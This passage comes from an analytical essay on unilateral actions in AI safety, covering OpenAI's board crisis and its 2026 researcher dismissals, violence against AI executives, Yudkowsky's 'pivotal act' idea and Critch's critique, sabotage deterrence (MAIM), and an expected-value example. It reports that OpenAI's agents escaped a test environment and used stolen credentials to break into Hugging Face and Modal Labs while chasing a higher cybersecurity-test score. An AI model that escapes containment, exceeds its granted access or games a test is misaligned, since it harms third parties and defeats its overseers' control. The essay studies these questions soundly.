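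The directors might also have lost control soon anyway, in which case they gave up less than it appears. Toner said Altman had already been trying to push her off the board over an academic paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit could still appoint and remove the directors of the business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had obtained commitments on safety oversight. Overall, the board's action probably set back its own cause, mainly by showing that staff and investors could overrule the people responsible for the mission.

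### The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

Three years later OpenAI's management dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026 and said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was.

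The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and both sides set out their positions publicly on 9 October. As background, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

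Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and says nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI calls the matter a "breach of trust" and says it had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

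If OpenAI is right, the three researchers decided on their own what outsiders should know. That is close to whistleblowing, and as with publishing PGP, nobody can take the information back. If the researchers are right, they didn't act unilaterally, because their employer had assigned them the work. Both sides could also be partly right, since a researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about a particular document. An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were.

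It is too early to score them on any of the three levels. The researchers say their direct aim was only to give METR and other companies what they needed, and the METR report did appear. They had no known legal aim before the dismissals. In their letter, they urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. They also say they fear that the company's handling of the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

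That fear is plausible, since staff can't tell how to avoid an offence they can't identify. It is also hard to test, because people who decide to stay silent rarely say so. The dismissals could equally draw more attention to outside evaluation and make it harder for OpenAI to cut METR's access. What OpenAI lets evaluators see over the next year will be better evidence of the effect than either side's statements.

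### Threats and violence

A few people have broken the law to oppose AI companies. The mildest cases involve Stop AI, a small group that has repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Police arrested several of its members in February 2025. The members had planned to be arrested because they wanted to argue at trial that the danger from AI justified the blockade. The blockades delayed some employees for a few hours but did not noticeably slow the company's work.

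Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an apparent threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said that one of its founders had allegedly assaulted another member and seemed to have abandoned non-violence. It expelled him and warned the police and AI companies. No attack is known to have followed.

The most serious case came on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a man from Texas. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman they thought might have helped him. She had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout two days before the attack. Moreno-Gama appeared in court on 8 July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary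 hearing and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, condemned the attack. Such groups find the attack repugnant, but they also have a strategic reason to condemn it quickly. They are asking legislators for a drastic change in the law, and their opponents would benefit greatly if the public associated that request with arson.

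An attack of this kind uses no new technology and has little in common with releasing a virus or a program. If the purpose was to make OpenAI slow down, it failed, because the company carried on and by the end of August the Pentagon had added ChatGPT to its portal. Even if an attack killed or frightened one executive, many other people could still build the same systems, which is also why a lone supplier's refusal fails. No court has yet established what the attacker wanted, so any firmer score on the direct or legal aim would be speculative.

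Nobody seems to have measured how the attack affected support for AI regulation or for the groups that seek it. Studies of radical flanks are a poor guide because they mostly tested disruption and property damage, not an attack on someone's home. Ordinary polls would probably not detect a modest effect. With 1,000 respondents before and 1,000 after, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. By the summer, any change in opinion could also have been a reaction to OpenAI's own agents breaking into another company's servers.

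## Would a decisive unilateral act with AI serve AI safety?

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 and Anthropic refused the Pentagon, other developers could carry on. A pivotal act is meant to stop them too. As far as anyone knows, nobody has attempted one, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and loosely comparable cases.

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest people to warn about advanced AI. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, he meant a hypothetical action involving powerful AI that would make "a large positive difference a billion years later". He kept the definition strict so people could not stretch it to cover any useful project. For example, raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 51% would be extremely valuable but not pivotal.

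*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition. They use it for anything that would stop or greatly delay dangerous AI, so even an attack by people on a single AI company might count. This looser meaning is easier to apply because we could tell within a few years whether rivals had stopped. Stopping them would be the direct aim, and humanity's survival the wider cause. The act usually has no legal aim because it is a substitute for a law that its supporters do not expect anyone to pass.

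### Why Yudkowsky thought one was necessary

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He believes that a sufficiently powerful AGI would kill everyone unless its developers had aligned it, meaning they had made its behaviour compatible with human survival. He also thinks they would have to get this right on the first serious try.

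He argues first that time is limited, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the powerful developers hold back together, weaker ones will eventually reach the same point. Restraint removes the time limit only if hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

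Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer cannot escape the problem by building an AI too weak to be dangerous, because that would not prevent a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a single very large task that stops the rest.

His usual illustration is an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. He says he does not advocate this and that it mildly overestimates what would be necessary, but he uses it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. A system able to act on that scale could also kill everybody, so it would be safe only if its designers had succeeded in making it safe. He therefore thinks there are no "pivotal weak acts", in which an AI too limited to be dangerous would stop every rival.

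The argument for a decisive act is about what survival would require, and much of *AGI Ruin* explains why developers are not on course to achieve it. Anyone who accepts the paper's whole list of dangers should expect an attempt at such an act with today's methods to end in disaster. The unilateralist's curse makes disaster more likely if several companies each judge whether their own system is safe enough.

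The most disputable premise is that people and governments could not stop the other developers without such a system. If they could, nobody would need to take the risk.

### The harm done by planning one

Andrew Critch criticised the idea of a decisive unilateral act in two essays in 2022, though he agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world let unsafe projects continue, one of them probably would. His main objection was that an organisation would have to intend such an act for years before it could carry it out, and that the intention would do harm throughout that time.

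Such an organisation would have to recruit people willing to be very hostile towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with it. As the team grew and people came and went, its members would know one another less well, and a new recruit who voiced an opinion common outside the team might seem disloyal. If the team obtained a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could intervene or defend themselves.

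Competitors would probably find out, if only from former employees. They would then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to cut corners to build AGI first. Critch added that the head of the company should be nervous too, because employees prepared to use AGI against another firm for the greater good might one day use it against their own.

Nobody has measured any of these effects. The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is some evidence for the internal effects, since OpenAI's directors badly misjudged the company's staff when making a much less drastic decision.

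Critch's alternative was for AI companies to persuade outsiders with evidence. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch objected to AI developers planning to hold the power to shut down an out-of-control AI, though not to humanity having some emergency means of doing so. He preferred what he called a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change.

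Defenders of pivotal acts replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting unilaterally without comparing it with getting the world's governments to act together. Trying to do that also has drawbacks, including the chance that the governments never act together. One of his critics thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for everyone's hostility. The critic gave no calculation for this estimate, but was right that the two options should be compared.

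A related reply was that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. If most institutions do not fear extinction, someone who does gains little by assigning the problem to the United Nations. Several people pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. Its dangers are much easier to understand than those of AI, and people had proposed many ways to regulate it, but the world had not banned it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get it banned first, since that should be vastly simpler.

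In May 2025 an American executive order stopped federal funding for the most dangerous work of this kind, though there is still no worldwide ban. The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. AI is harder to restrict because AI companies have far more money at stake than virologists. But lawmakers may take more interest in AI, because an AI that could overthrow a government threatens them.

Yudkowsky also objected that Critch's process sounded less frightening only because it was vague. If many countries installed the means to shut down dangerous AI, somebody would have to inspect their computers and decide what to do about a country that refused. The objection is reasonable, because any worldwide limit on AI needs some coercion, whoever imposes it. Critch's version differs mainly in how many people have agreed to it beforehand.

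The defenders had more trouble explaining what would happen after a successful act. Governments whose companies had lost their computers would regard the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself against their armies, they would destroy it, rebuild the factories and resume the race with less trust than before. The team would therefore need to become something close to a world government, and an AI that could do this safely might be no easier to build than one that was safe in general. Some defenders suggested acts that would rely on persuasion or leave lasting obstacles to rebuilding, but did not claim these were realistic.

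Another suggestion was that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer who happened to be able to carry one out should do so. This would avoid recruiting a team of zealots. It would do little to reduce rivals' fear, because if they knew that responsible developers followed this rule, they would have to treat whoever was in the lead as a threat.

### The test of 2026

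In 2022, nobody knew whether a frightening demonstration would persuade outsiders to act. Four years later, one happened by accident when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that the agents had also broken into another company, Modal Labs, and had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused training its models. Altman, who had long favoured fast progress, said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

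A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that senior executives signed it, and the reference list of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a later total of 1,386 signatories. They wrote that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

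This was much less than a halt. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, and that they disagreed among themselves. They agreed with Yudkowsky that one company's restraint would achieve little, but responded by asking a government for help.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already asking for binding rules before the escape. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described politics as moving far more slowly than AI. He wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let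 the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

By September Amodei had decided that testing was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Within days, the heads of several of the largest AI companies had joined the call, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. In a sequel that November, Amodei proposed that Congress require outside testing, give the government power to block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Some of the resistance comes from suspicion of his motives, and Amodei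 acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors.

Legislators also reacted. In August, because of the Hugging Face incident, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to a bill called the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the leading developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to move faster than governments. By then members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

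None of the main proposals was law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer that month, describes three of them. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, or about July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

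A federal AI bill may not pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono works for the Cato Institute, which shares that preference, but the veto is a real constraint. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, rather than the states, must take decisive action now. Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to agree on a global framework within a year.

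So Critch was largely right that evidence could win over influential people. The leaders of rival companies have publicly asked for a slower pace, which few people expected in 2022. His critics' doubts about what would follow remain unanswered, because no government has yet set a binding limit on the pace of AI development. It is still early. OpenAI disclosed the escape less than five months ago, and Britain took twelve years to regulate IVF. But by Yudkowsky's estimate, the world would have only about two years after the first dangerous system, so legislation at its usual speed might still be too slow.

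Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, now puts its effort into an agreement between governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and other MIRI researchers, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current AI. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for a moratorium and said its members should be willing to enforce it militarily. Countries outside the agreement would doubtless regard such enforcement as a unilateral act, though many governments would have approved it in advance.

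### Sabotage by rival states

Governments might also stop one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that rivals would preventively sabotage any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war. The threats would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and possibly to wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a world may be the default.

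Such sabotage resembles a pivotal act because one party disables another's AI project without its consent. It differs in that states already have the means to attempt it and would announce the threat in the hope of never carrying it out. If this approach worked, it would undermine Yudkowsky's claim that only a dangerously powerful AI could stop the other developers.

Nuclear deterrence depends on fear of retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a short calculation to show why the same fear might not restrain an AI race. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch. With probability π it succeeds and brings a gain V, and otherwise the attacker suffers destruction D. The attacker breaks even when

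πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so the smallest gain that would justify a strike is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1, D = 100 and a 10% chance of success, V* is 910. If D doubles, V* rises to 1,810, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the race to AGI, the paper assumes that a leader who loses control of its AI ruins the follower as well. A state that holds back can therefore suffer the same disaster, so making the disaster larger adds much less reason to wait than it does with a first strike. Threats of sabotage are meant to restore a penalty that falls only on the state that races.

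MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage is probably too small a penalty to deter a government from pursuing superintelligence. Sabotage mostly causes delay, because developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and switch off affected machines before the damage spreads. In exercises where players took the roles of the United States and China, the two sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. A government that believes superintelligence would bring permanent security, or that a rival's would bring destruction, may well accept a delay. To deter it, others would have to threaten something much worse than damage to its AI project, with a much greater risk of war.

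It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors. MIRI replies that this comes very late and that companies will approach it gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to object. Threats are supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to make the threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that states cannot see each other's progress well enough. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that victims might not know who had attacked them and that the ability to retaliate is uncertain.

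Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that sabotage is meant to pre-empt a dangerous project, so it does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who was responsible. They argue that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also say that deterrence can work without precise limits, as it does now even though nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response. Their best point is that sabotage could be useful even if it only delayed a project, because it could give states time and a motive to agree on inspections.

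They are less convincing on whether the threats would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that AI projects may become very resistant to covert sabotage, in which case deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile attacks. Researchers at the RAND Corporation called the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Both descriptions can be true, but we can't infer from either whether the target would back down or strike back.

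States might also hold back for selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or pause, and distinguishes catastrophe from a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser survives. A government that thinks racing is likely to end in catastrophe may prefer a moratorium even if no one threatens it. In that case, showing governments that racing is dangerous could produce some of the restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from sabotage.

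### What carries over from the earlier cases

Rabbit smugglers and encryption programmers were in a very different position from a company with the most powerful AI in the world, but some of what helped or hurt them would also matter for the company.

The most important factor is probably whether the actor needs anyone's permission afterwards. He Jiankui did, whereas the New Zealand smugglers did not. After a pivotal act, somebody would have to monitor chip factories and data centres for decades, even though in theory such an act settles the matter permanently and needs nobody's approval. Only governments have the inspectors, courts and police to do this openly, and an actor who had just attacked their property would be badly placed to ask them to.

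The rabbit virus also shows the risk of irreversible acts, because it stayed in New Zealand for good while much of its benefit faded. A pivotal act could likewise bring a temporary benefit and permanent harm. Rivals might recover within a few years, since they could build new chips and would still know how to train models, but deaths, a war or an AI that had escaped its makers' control could not be undone. An act that permanently prevented recovery would avoid this problem, but nobody could correct it if it turned out to be a mistake.

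PGP and the homemade insulin systems had users who wanted them and would have fought to keep them. A pivotal act would take something away from people, many of whom use AI every day, and those it saved would not know that they had been in danger. Regulators eventually tolerated the insulin systems because patients could show that they were healthier. The people behind a pivotal act would have only a forecast to show, and the better the act worked, the harder it would be to check whether the forecast had been right.

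Acting in secret would be much harder too. A few farmers could hide a virus, and Luke Iseman could launch a balloon before anyone noticed, but developing the most advanced AI takes thousands of employees and enormous data centres. Staff also move between rival companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Secrecy would also rule out the consultation that might reveal a mistake. If the plan leaked, the public would probably distrust it because it had been concealed, whatever the actual risk, as Alameda's council did with the sea-salt experiment there.

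Finally, no actor in the earlier cases had to fear a foreign army. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how other governments might react if the United States seemed about to obtain powerful AI well before anyone else. They might fear for their countries' survival and be tempted to start a preventive conflict. An American company preparing to shut down every other AI project would give them more reason for that fear, and they might not believe that the US government knew nothing about it. Such a backlash could begin before the act and prevent it, whereas regulators in the earlier cases mostly reacted to something that had already happened or that a company had announced.

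### A worked example

Some invented figures help identify which quantities matter in the argument between Critch and his critics. Suppose humanity has a 0.30 chance of coming safely through the development of advanced AI if nobody prepares a pivotal act. A successful act raises the chance to 0.80, and a failed one lowers it to 0.15. A team that prepares an act has a 0.3 chance of attempting it, and an attempt works half the time.

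If the team makes an attempt, the chance of safety is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.475.

This is well above 0.30, so someone who looks only at the act itself will want to prepare one. But in 70% of cases the team prepares and never makes an attempt. The world then has the distrust and racing that Critch describes without any of the benefit. Write b for the chance of safety in those cases. The overall chance is

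0.3 × 0.475 + 0.7 × b = 0.1425 + 0.7b.

If preparation leaves b at 0.25, the total is 0.3175, slightly better than doing nothing. If it leaves b at 0.20, the total is 0.2825, slightly worse. Preparing and doing nothing are equal when b is 0.225. With these figures, preparing an act is worthwhile only if the preparation lowers b by less than 7.5 percentage points.

The result also depends on how likely the act is to work:

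| Chance that an attempt works | Total if b = 0.25 | Total if b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2785 | 0.2435 |
| 0.5 | 0.3175 | 0.2825 |
| 0.7 | 0.3565 | 0.3215 |

A team that believes its act has a 0.7 chance of working would go ahead in either column, since both totals exceed 0.30. If the true chance is 0.5, going ahead would be right in one column and wrong in the other. At 0.3, it would be wrong in both. Because of the unilateralist's curse, teams should lower their estimates before using them.

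Successful persuasion also makes preparation less attractive. Suppose the chance of safety without any pivotal act rises from 0.30 to 0.40 because governments are starting to act, and that preparation still lowers this chance by five points when no attempt follows, so that b is 0.35. The total chance of safety with preparation is then 0.3875, which is worse than the 0.40 without it. If governments fail and the chance without an act falls to 0.10, the total with the same five-point reduction is 0.1775, and preparation looks worthwhile. This explains much of the disagreement. Yudkowsky and his defenders assume a very low chance of survival, so almost any plan with a reasonable prospect of success is an improvement.

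Even for a pessimist, though, 0.5 is a generous estimate of the chance of success. *AGI Ruin* itself gives reasons to think nobody can yet make a sufficiently powerful system safe. If an attempt had only a 5% chance of working, the chance of safety after an attempt would be 0.1825, and with b at 0.05 the total would be just under 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 from doing nothing.

The harm from preparation is the hardest quantity to estimate, but it has probably grown since 2022, when there was little cooperation between AI companies to lose. Company leaders are now publicly asking for a slower pace, and legislators are considering mandatory outside inspections. If one company were found to be planning to disable the others, its rivals would have good reason to withdraw from those efforts, and governments might start treating AI companies as military threats.
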